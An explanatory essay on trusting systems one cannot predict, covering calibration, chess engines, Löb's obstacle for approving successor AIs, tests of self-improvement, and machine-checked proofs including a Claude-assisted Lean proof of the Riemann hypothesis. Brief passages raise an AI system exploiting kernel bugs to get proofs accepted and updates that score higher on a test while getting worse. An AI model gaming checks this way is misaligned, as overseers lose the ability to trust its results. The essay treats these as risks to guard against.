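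A model can have a hallucination rate of 50% even though far fewer than half of its answers are false. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and its hallucination rate imply that it got about 65% of all questions right and 17% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, and the same calculation gives about 59% right and 5% wrong. Someone who can easily spot false answers might prefer Claude, because it gives more right ones. For someone who can't, Gemini is the better choice if a false answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

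### What calibration measures

Penalties for wrong answers help only a model that can estimate its own chance of being right. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, at every level of confidence. If it gives 1,000 answers with 70% confidence, about 700 should be correct. If only 550 are, the model is overconfident. Measurements reprinted by Kalai and colleagues show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training, and less so after reinforcement learning.

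Good calibration requires little knowledge. In a town where it rains on 300 of every 1,000 days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster says "90%" on 250 days, of which 225 are rainy, and "10%" on the other 750, of which 75 are rainy. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but is much more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

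A different score, the average squared difference between each forecast and what happened, distinguishes the two forecasters. Rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.09, where lower is better.

### Calibrated forecasts from someone who knows nothing

The first forecaster knew how often it rains in the town. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run without knowing this, whatever the weather does. It needs only its own past forecasts and a record of whether it rained on those days. Even an opponent who knows the method and chooses the weather each day cannot prevent calibration, as long as the forecaster makes a random choice that the opponent cannot foresee.

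Without that random choice, the opponent could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise.

A simplified version of the method allows only forecasts of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each forecast, the forecaster keeps a balance, the number of rainy days that followed it minus the number the forecast implied. If 45 of the 100 days forecast at 40% were rainy, the balance for 40% is +5. The balance for 0% can never be negative and the balance for 100% can never be positive, so there must be two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has a balance of zero or more and the higher one has a balance of zero or less. The forecaster chooses between those two at random, with better odds for the one whose balance is closer to zero.

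Suppose the balances are +5 for 40% and −5 for 50%, so the forecaster tosses a fair coin.

| Weather | If the forecast was 40% | If the forecast was 50% | Average move away from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +5 becomes +5.6 | −5 becomes −4.5 | 0.05 |
| Dry | +5 becomes +4.6 | −5 becomes −5.5 | 0.05 |

The average is the same whatever the opponent chooses, and it is small because the two forecasts are so close together. Over many days, the forecasts match the frequencies to within about one step of the scale, except for forecasts that are rarely used. Making the steps finer can bring the match as close as desired.

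A weather forecaster can become calibrated by adjusting its forecasts to fit its past record, without ever examining the weather conditions. Good calibration alone is therefore no evidence that a forecaster knows anything about its subject. To show such knowledge, it must also give different forecasts in cases that turn out differently.

Suppose a language model gets 600 of 1,000 answers right. If it gives every answer 60% confidence, it is calibrated, but its scores don't show the user which answers to check. If it instead gives 500 answers 95% confidence and the rest 25%, and is right on 475 and 125 of them respectively, it is equally calibrated, and the user knows to check the low-confidence answers first. A distribution shift, such as from questions about capital cities to questions about rare diseases, could still make these confidence levels unreliable.

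## Relying on a chess program whose moves cannot be predicted

Anyone who could predict every move of a world chess champion could play as well as the champion by making the predicted moves. An ordinary player can't predict those moves, but can be almost certain that the champion will beat a beginner. Likewise, no human can predict every move of today's best chess programs, but anyone can be almost certain that they will beat a human. IBM's engineers did not know which moves their program Deep Blue would make when it beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and they could not have beaten Kasparov themselves.

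Yudkowsky used an imagined game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, Mr G, to ask what it means to believe that one player is stronger than another. A weak player trying to predict the next move can only name the best move they can find, which would be the same whether Kasparov or Mr G had to play it. Their belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only their prediction of the result, and a win for Mr G would be evidence against that belief.

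The path of a pinball is also hard to predict, although the ball nearly always ends up in the hole at the bottom. Someone who knew the odds of every bounce could calculate where the ball would end up. The same method fails for Kasparov, because a weak player who calculated the result from their own odds for each of Kasparov's moves would be simulating a weak player, and would expect Mr G to win. To predict the result correctly, they have to know that Kasparov chooses his moves in order to win.

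Even a thermostat allows such predictions. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict tomorrow's room temperature more easily than when the heating will come on, because the thermostat adjusts the heating to suit the weather.

### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess-playing computer in his 1971 article "Intentional Systems".

A person taking the physical stance predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. Dennett thought people mostly do this when something isn't working as it should. The blog post *Intentional systems* (2023) gives the example of matches that don't light because they are wet. Predicting a chess move this way would mean following the current through billions of transistors.

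A person taking the design stance uses knowledge of the program to work out its response to each move, assuming that nothing breaks down. The easiest way is to run a second copy, which would predict every move and would also let its owner play at the program's level.

A person who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as if it wanted to win and knew the rules and the position, and expects it to do whatever is rational. As Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains, Dennett's test is whether treating the machine this way predicts what it will do, regardless of whether it really has beliefs and desires, and good chess computers pass.

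A person who takes the intentional stance assumes the computer will play rationally, and so predicts that it will take a queen it can safely capture. In harder positions the person cannot tell which move is rational, but can still predict who will win. The intentional stance is then an abstraction that leaves out the moves and keeps the goal. However, it gives no warning of faults. If a bug made the program crash whenever a game passed 200 moves, a person could predict the crash from reading the code but not from assuming rational play.

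### Evidence of the goal and the skill

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but can confidently predict that they will arrive at the airport. This prediction depends on the friend wanting the visitor to catch the flight, being able to plan a route, and knowing the city.

Relying on a chess program to win requires evidence of both its skill and its goal. A champion who wants to let a six-year-old niece win will lose more reliably than a beginner would, and many beginners who want to win lack the skill to do it.

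Chess players measure skill by results, using the Elo rating system. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The calculation uses no information about how either player plays. But a rating comes from ordinary games, so it may be a poor guide if an opponent has studied a program to find positions that confuse it.

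A program's goal is harder to establish from its record of results, because different goals can lead to the same results for a long time. A program that aims to win and one that aims to capture as many pieces as possible might both beat every weak opponent. The difference would matter only when a stronger opponent offered a piece as bait.

Knowing the goal also helps little in predicting anything the goal leaves out. The visitor can expect to reach the airport but can't tell whether the friend will jump a red light on the way. This doesn't matter in a chess game, where only the result counts.

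### Approving a successor

A machine deciding whether to build a more intelligent one would face the same problem. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call reasoning about a smarter successor Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises their argument that the original agent has to think about its successor abstractly, because an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor.

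The usual model of a rational agent has no such limit. It chooses an action by working out the best action in every situation that might arise later, then reasoning backwards to the present. By contrast, *Vingean Reflection*, a discussion of open problems in the field, defines a Vingean agent as one that can choose without having planned all its future actions.

Such an agent needs a single statement that covers every action its successor might take, including actions it has never thought of:

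for every action a, if the successor takes a, then a is safe.

Suppose the successor acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. The agent can check this by reading the successor's code, so it can establish that

for every action a, if the successor takes a, then there is a proof that a is safe.

To get from the second statement to the first, the agent has to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, the agent must prove within that system that the system's own proofs about safety can be trusted.

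### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this is impossible except where it is useless. Let T be a proof system that includes basic arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem says that

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system cannot show that proving a statement would guarantee its truth unless it can already prove the statement.

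The derivation needs three facts about T, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- If T proves A, then T also proves □A.
- T can prove that it is able to combine proofs: □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- T can prove a version of the first fact about itself: □A → □□A.

It also needs a sentence L that refers to itself. L says "if T proves L, then φ", so T can prove that L is equivalent to □L → φ. Kurt Gödel had shown how to build such sentences. The argument then goes as follows:

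1. L implies □L → φ, and T can prove that it proves this: □(L → (□L → φ)).
2. Combining proofs twice gives □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. Since □L → □□L, it follows that □L → □φ.
4. Now suppose T trusts itself about φ, so that it proves □φ → φ. With step 3, this gives □L → φ.
5. That is exactly what L says, so T has proved L.
6. T can therefore prove □L.
7. Steps 4 and 6 give φ.

These steps work for any statement φ. If φ is "emptying the reservoir is safe", an agent that accepts "if I can prove that emptying the reservoir is safe, it is safe" can prove that emptying it is safe without knowing anything about reservoirs. An agent that trusted its proofs about every action could prove that every action was safe.

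So the agent can trust the successor's proof about an action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. The successor uses the same methods that the agent relies on, so this doesn't mean that the successor is dangerous.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows how odd this is with an example adapted from work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. A machine is allowed to take an action only after it has proved a sentence A. It builds an assistant that uses the same proof system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can infer that A is provable, but not that A is true. It has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it can already predict the result. If the proof is too long to check, the machine can never act.

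### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give the successor a weaker proof system. If we add to T the assumption that whatever T proves is true, an agent using the enlarged system can trust a successor that uses T, but not one that uses the enlarged system itself. An agent could start with 100 such layers and give each successor one fewer than its parent. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and after 100 generations no layers are left, so the last agent can't trust a new successor in this way.

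Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid this decline, both with strange side effects. The first uses an endless series of systems, in which system number n trusts the next one if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. If set theory is consistent, no number encodes such a proof. However, the agent's own system proves that some number does encode one, so the agent believes that set theory contradicts itself. The second method adds an unspecified number k to the system and lowers it by one with each act of trust. From outside, we can see that k may be as large as we like, but it is unclear what k would mean to the agent.

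Another approach, Weaver notes, is to let the machine act if it proves that A is provable. This solves the problem of the assistant but doesn't cover every case. The machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable", which ought to be enough for it to act, yet be unable to prove either half.

Weaver's own proposal lets the machine act on sentences that are "assertible", meaning that a perfect justification for them exists. The system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, but it gives up the general rule that assertible sentences are true and the assumption that each sentence is either assertible or not. Weaver proves that the system will never label a false statement of arithmetic assertible, as long as the arithmetic it builds on is sound. This proof comes from outside the system, so the designers have to decide whether assertibility is good enough to act on.

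The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the obstacle was never much of a problem, because any agent that uses a logic must already believe, outside that logic, that the logic's proofs are sound, and this belief covers other agents' proofs too. This describes mathematicians fairly well. For a machine, however, somebody has to turn that belief into a rule about when to act, and a simple rule may have the same gaps as the one Weaver rejected.

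In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin would require every self-modification to come with a proof. The system then checks the proof instead of trusting whoever found it, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Under this approach, safety requires the line-by-line work in Weaver's example, and the proofs protect only properties that somebody has written down precisely enough to prove.

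### Trusting one's later beliefs

Löb's theorem is about proof, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it doesn't carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. Logical induction, a later theory, showed how such an agent could trust itself. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe a reasoner that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved. Like Kosoy's forecaster, it treats its probabilities as prices for bets, and it must set them so that no efficient betting strategy with limited losses can make unlimited profits.

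From this requirement alone, they prove that in the long run the reasoner satisfies a rule that is roughly

P_now( φ | P_later(φ) > p ) ≥ p.

If the reasoner learns that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely, it should consider φ at least 95% likely now, even if it had thought φ unlikely. This rule has the same form as one for deferring to an expert, with the reasoner's later self as the expert.

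It holds only roughly because of sentences such as "my later probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the reasoner learns that the later probability will be exactly 0.5, it can see that the sentence is false and should give it a probability near zero. The full paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), explains that the paradox goes away if the reasoner learns only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, in which case it gives the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5.

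A logical inductor can also learn to believe a source that makes claims faster than the inductor can verify them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received brilliant results without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. In their version of the story, Hardy verifies enough of these results to start believing new ones long before he can prove them.

The theory does not yet provide a way to approve a successor. The self-trust theorem describes what happens eventually, with no useful limit on how long it takes. The known algorithm is very inefficient and does not make decisions. The theorem also concerns a later self that is the same reasoner after more thought, whereas a successor could have a new design.

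Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, consider agents that do make decisions. They say that an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't modify that version given the chance. They sketch a proof that an agent of a certain kind never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it doesn't know which actions it will take. But one of their assumptions requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that the assumption almost breaks the rule that an agent can't foresee its successor's choices.

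### Testing a successor instead

Developers generally approve a new version of a program by testing it, but this has a limit. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider a gate, which is any automatic procedure that examines a proposed update and always ends by accepting or rejecting it. They prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else for all possible programs.

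The proof uses an update that runs the gate on itself. The update gives the wrong answer to a certain task if the gate accepts it and the right answer if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is a mistake. A gate that makes some of its decisions at random also cannot be right at least two-thirds of the time on every update.

The theorem does not rule out cautious gates. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update, and a more useful one could accept only the updates it can verify, though it would miss some improvements. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can be perfect by a weaker standard, if it judges updates only by their performance within a fixed running time. But that guarantee covers only the time-limited test. They construct a series of updates in which each one scores higher on the test than the last but is worse by the true measure.

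### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People could depend less on a stronger player if they could learn what it knows. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract new chess ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. Mathematicians who simplify proofs found by machines have a similar aim.

The researchers assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of numbers that AlphaZero's network computes for a position. They took positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, one of them 75 Elo points stronger, so that the ideas were likely to be ones it had learned late in training. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. They then looked for the simplest direction v that separated the two:

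minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t.

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the network's numbers after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, respectively. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small makes most entries zero. When the idea is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Many of these directions matched ideas that humans already had or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving that concept. They trained this version on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

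The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and found the main patterns in the network's response to each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games consistently described it better than those from the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original ones. Passing this filter shows only that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than the sampled human games, so a human may still have had the idea before.

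Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's choice. The study reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
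|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, one of them by only a single puzzle. If studying had made no difference and each player had been equally likely to go up or down, all four would have gone up one time in 16. The players got different puzzles after studying than before, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty may have varied. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied something else in between, so some of the gain could have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle.

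The players' comments are more informative than their scores. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to e3. One grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3, but after seeing AlphaZero's line called the detour clever and explained that it lures the black pawn to h6, where White can use it to open an attack. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. On another concept, giving up material for space, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed it in a later one.

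### Are some truths closed to human minds?

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that humans lack but could learn. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anything is beyond human understanding. Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that a mind cannot grasp a truth if it cannot form the concepts that the truth requires. A monkey cannot understand what an electron is, and McGinn thought that humans likewise cannot understand how brains produce consciousness. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly separates problems, which humans may be able to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. A rat can learn many mazes but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky sees no reason why the human mind, which also evolved, should be free of such limits.

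The physicist David Deutsch disagrees, arguing in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand any explanation that anything else can. One general-purpose computer can do any calculation that another can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks human minds are universal in a similar way. A more intelligent being might think faster or remember more, but humans can make up the difference with notebooks and computers. On this view, the rat's limits are no guide to human limits because its mind is not universal.

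Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from calculating to understanding. A person with enough paper could work through every step of AlphaZero's program and learn nothing about chess. Deutsch can reply that understanding is itself a computation, so a human brain could in principle perform it. But a brain that could run the right computation might have no way of finding it, and McGinn's claim is about which concepts a mind can reach.

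The grandmaster study is evidence against the simple argument that superhuman skill implies knowledge humans cannot grasp, because humans seem to have picked up some of AlphaZero's knowledge from a handful of examples. It is weak evidence against McGinn and Chomsky, though, because the grandmaster could explain the bishop's detour in terms that chess players already use. The new ideas seem to have been unfamiliar combinations of familiar ones, whereas McGinn's claim is about concepts that humans cannot form at all. The filters would also have removed any concept that the student network couldn't learn, and those concepts might include the ones hardest for people.

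The failures don't support McGinn and Chomsky either. A player who misses a move after studying four examples may only need more examples. Their view would have better support if other machines easily learned a concept that strong players still could not use after years of teaching. Even then, Deutsch could say that the teaching was bad.

A person who learned all of AlphaZero's concepts would still not play as well as AlphaZero, partly because it examines far more positions than a human can in the time allowed for a move. A grandmaster who understood every idea behind its play would often be unable to predict its next move, but could still reasonably expect it to win.

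## Machine-checked proofs that nobody has read in full

People can judge a chess program only by its results, but they can check a mathematical proof step by step, whoever or whatever wrote it. Some proofs, however, have so many steps that only a computer can check them all. The first famous example was the proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without neighbouring countries sharing a colour.

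### The four-colour theorem

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some map needs five colours, and considered the smallest such map. It cannot contain a country with exactly three neighbours. If it did, they could merge that country into a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, and restore the country in a colour that none of its neighbours has.

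Countries with more neighbours are harder to handle. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to 1,936 arrangements of countries, as Yu and Jia (2025) recount in *Truth Without Comprehension*. The smallest map that needed five colours would have to contain at least one of these arrangements, and a computer showed that it could not contain any. For each arrangement, the program had to account for every possible colouring of the ring of countries around it. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings, even when those that differ only by swapping colours are counted as one.

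In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Until then a mathematician could survey a proof, meaning read all of it and see that it was right. Nobody could do that with the computer's part, so belief in the theorem depended partly on evidence that the machine had worked properly. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians know the theorem partly by experiment, as physicists know their results. He imagined a Martian genius named Simon, who proves many theorems in the ordinary way, then starts announcing that he has verified proofs too long to write down. The other Martians trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a reason. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer was the same kind of argument, except that we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

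Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people check whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, Appel and Haken had only used a new way of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that a mathematician who does a long multiplication on paper also relies on the experience that people who calculate carefully usually get the right answer. The history of the theorem supports them, because Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that any mathematician could survey, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it only 11 years later.

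These replies reduce the difference between the computer and the mathematician with a pencil, but only because they rest on the premise that ordinary proofs also depend on experience, so Tymoczko's claim still holds but applies to all long proofs.

Haken was not much troubled that the proof had not been printed in full. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) describes how Haken told a congress in 1978 that the computer could print the whole proof, perhaps on 30,000 pages, and asked who would want to see it. Haken distinguished the proof, which is the complete sequence of elementary steps, from the demonstration, which is what a person reads. People could understand why checking the arrangements was enough, and had left only the checking to a machine.

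In the 1990s four other mathematicians found a simpler version of the proof, with 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, finished writing the whole argument, including the part people had done by hand, in a form that a program named Coq could check against fixed rules of logic. Anyone worried about errors in Appel and Haken's special-purpose programs could now rely instead on Coq, which many other people used and tested.

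### The Riemann hypothesis

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann put forward his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. If the real part of s is greater than 1, then

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to all other complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis says that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½.

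These zeros determine how much the number of primes differs from a simple estimate. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate gives about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The hypothesis implies that the error at one million is at most about 550 and grows only a little faster than the square root of the limit below which primes are counted.

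On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper, along with a proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The proof had 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

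Alpöge and Claude had begun serious work on 6 October. In his note, which the newsletter thezvi quotes, Alpöge says that he chose to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and that Claude then went far beyond him. His example involves theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X theta lifts, so a sum over the primes up to one million would need a thousand.

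Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*. He could explain how the work began but not yet all of the strategy, whereas Appel and Haken could explain their whole strategy and had left only the routine cases to a machine.

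A day later the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, issued a joint statement certifying that the proof was correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks, and Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the details of his own. The checkers confirmed three things:

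- The final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib had already defined it.
- The proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A proof that had secretly assumed the hypothesis, or left a gap, would have shown an extra one.
- Several independent checking programs accept every step. In Sutherland's tests, one named nanoda took about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, a little over three.

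Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science (2026). The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, will not consider paying until at least two years after publication, and then only if mathematicians generally accept the result.

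### Why it doesn't matter who wrote the proof

If someone says that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97, anyone can check this with one multiplication, even though the factors may have been hard to find. It does not matter whether the person found them by a clever method or by luck.

A Lean proof works the same way, although the check is longer. A small program in Lean, called the kernel, decides whether a proof is valid. It applies a fixed set of rules, such as that "A" and "if A, then B" together give B, and rejects any step that does not follow from them. Claude may have tried thousands of bad ideas, and the finished code may contain many useless steps, but neither can make a false conclusion pass. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, tells users they need to trust only the kernel, not him or the tools that help them write proofs.

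Mathematicians don't have to trust Claude the way Tymoczko's Martians had to trust Simon. Hardwig's patient relied on a doctor who could assess the evidence, but here only a program has checked the whole proof, so mathematicians need to judge whether that program checks proofs correctly.

Kernels sometimes have bugs. Yu and Jia mention one that briefly let Coq certify false theorems. One safeguard is to use several kernels written by different people in different languages, since they are unlikely to share a mistake, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The Lean Kernel Arena runs many such kernels on the same tests. Using several kernels matters more when an AI system writes the proof, because a system rewarded whenever a kernel accepts its proof might come upon a bug that no honest mathematician would have hit.

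Two of the checkers used in November, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. These formal proofs add confidence, but some trust is still needed because a proof that Lean's rules never lead to a contradiction has to assume something beyond those rules, for reasons closely related to Löb's theorem.

Another danger is that Lean files are programs, which can do other things while a computer processes them. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code anywhere in a project could spoil the check or destroy files. The November checks therefore used an export of the proof, a bare record of definitions and steps that cannot run anything. Reservoir, Lean's package index, also describes a tool for checking a stranger's proof. The user writes the theorem and leaves the proof blank, the stranger supplies a completed file, and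 the tool checks that the theorem is the same and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It is unsafe to open the stranger's file in Lean first, because it might alter the user's own copy of the theorem.

Yu and Jia argue that this leads to a regress, since a kernel depends on a compiler, an operating system and a chip, any of which might be faulty. That is true in principle, but a chance fault in one computer would not reappear on other people's machines, and a systematic one would have to make different programs wrongly accept the same step. Belief in the Riemann hypothesis is still partly empirical in Tymoczko's sense, but it is far better supported than belief in most long proofs that only a few referees have read.

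### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Understanding AI writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. This is right about the steps, but a kernel does not know what people meant to prove. Here is a complete Lean proof that passes every check:

```
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

The part before ":=" is the claim that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0. In ordinary mathematics this is false, because 1/x is never zero and 1/0 has no value. But division in Lean has to return a number for every input, so Mathlib sets 1/0 equal to 0. The rest of the line supplies 0 as x and has Lean simplify using this convention.

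The convention causes no contradictions, because rules such as x × (1/x) = 1 apply in Mathlib only when x is not 0. But someone who does not know about the convention can misunderstand the theorem. A more careful statement would require an x that is not 0 and for which 1/x = 0, and Lean can prove that there is no such number.

The zeta function is similarly undefined at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Mathlib has to give it a value there. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis therefore excludes that point: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that included this statement. The statement therefore existed before Alpöge and Claude began their proof, and the people who wrote it had no stake in making it easy to prove.

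Someone still has to check that Mathlib's ζ is the right function, and theorems can serve as tests. Mathlib contains proofs that its function equals the sum above when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is smooth everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a reader who knows this can skip Mathlib's construction of it. Sutherland also checked whether the new proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

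In June 2026 someone advertised a Lean proof that P = NP, a famous claim about which problems computers can solve quickly. PostQuantum reports that the project had defined its main proposition as "True", which Lean can prove in one step.

Careful people can also make this kind of mistake. Thomas Hales's project to check the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls, produced a bound on density with an error term c/r, where r is the size of the region. A critic later noticed that c could depend on the packing, while the intended statement needed a single c for all packings. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a c", and the kernel accepts a proof of either.

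### How much is left for people to read

This last example comes from *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), which also measures how much reading such checks require. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs. The proofs totalled 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. A person who trusted the kernel therefore had to read only the statements, about a quarter of one per cent of the material.

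This small part was still hard to read. The 12 files of statements contained 218 definitions of their own, although each file could use all of Mathlib. One result was a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes about infinite groups. Its statement took 223 lines and included 22 new definitions, so a reader needed to be an expert in that field and know Lean well. OpenAI's records listed the whole collection as reviewed by AI agents.

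A dispute about this result began within a day and was still unresolved four weeks later. Critics said that the groups in the proof did not meet one of the conjecture's conditions. Kallel and El Louadi take no side, but say that the Lean statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, that point is settled, because the kernel would have rejected the proof if the groups did not meet the condition. Readers then only needed to check that the other definitions were right.

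Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can do this final reading. A machine could check that a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean only if it had a formal version of that meaning, which someone would then have to check. Tests like those for the zeta function can make a mistake very unlikely, and an AI system could suggest more of them, but a person still has to decide whether they are the right tests. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had largely done this before the proof existed, which helps explain why the joint statement could come out in a day.

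The kernel also spares readers from having to search for mistakes. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once, according to Understanding AI. When a result comes only as an ordinary paper, readers have to check it themselves, and they can easily miss a wrong sign on page 40. A kernel rejects any argument that depends on a wrong sign, as it does with any other false step.

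### What is lost without understanding

Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reprints a news report in which Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. His complaint is that an author who publishes a proof is normally expected to explain it, and Alpöge left much of the explaining to others. Conrad did not say that the proof was wrong.

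Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, thinks the loss is greater than that. He quotes Henri Poincaré, who wrote that understanding a theory requires knowing why one chose a route as well as knowing that no obstacle blocks it. Gamburd accepts the four-colour proof because people understood its strategy. He expects AI systems to produce proofs too strange and tangled for anyone to grasp in a lifetime, because their training rewards proofs that pass the kernel's check, and the kernel doesn't check readability.

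Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports the Fields medalist Terence Tao's view that a machine's proof can be entirely correct and still lack the "penumbra" of insight that people gain while working on a problem. Someone who spends months on a proof learns which approaches fail and which steps matter. Tao divides mathematical work into finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. He thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two stages but cannot complete the other three alone.

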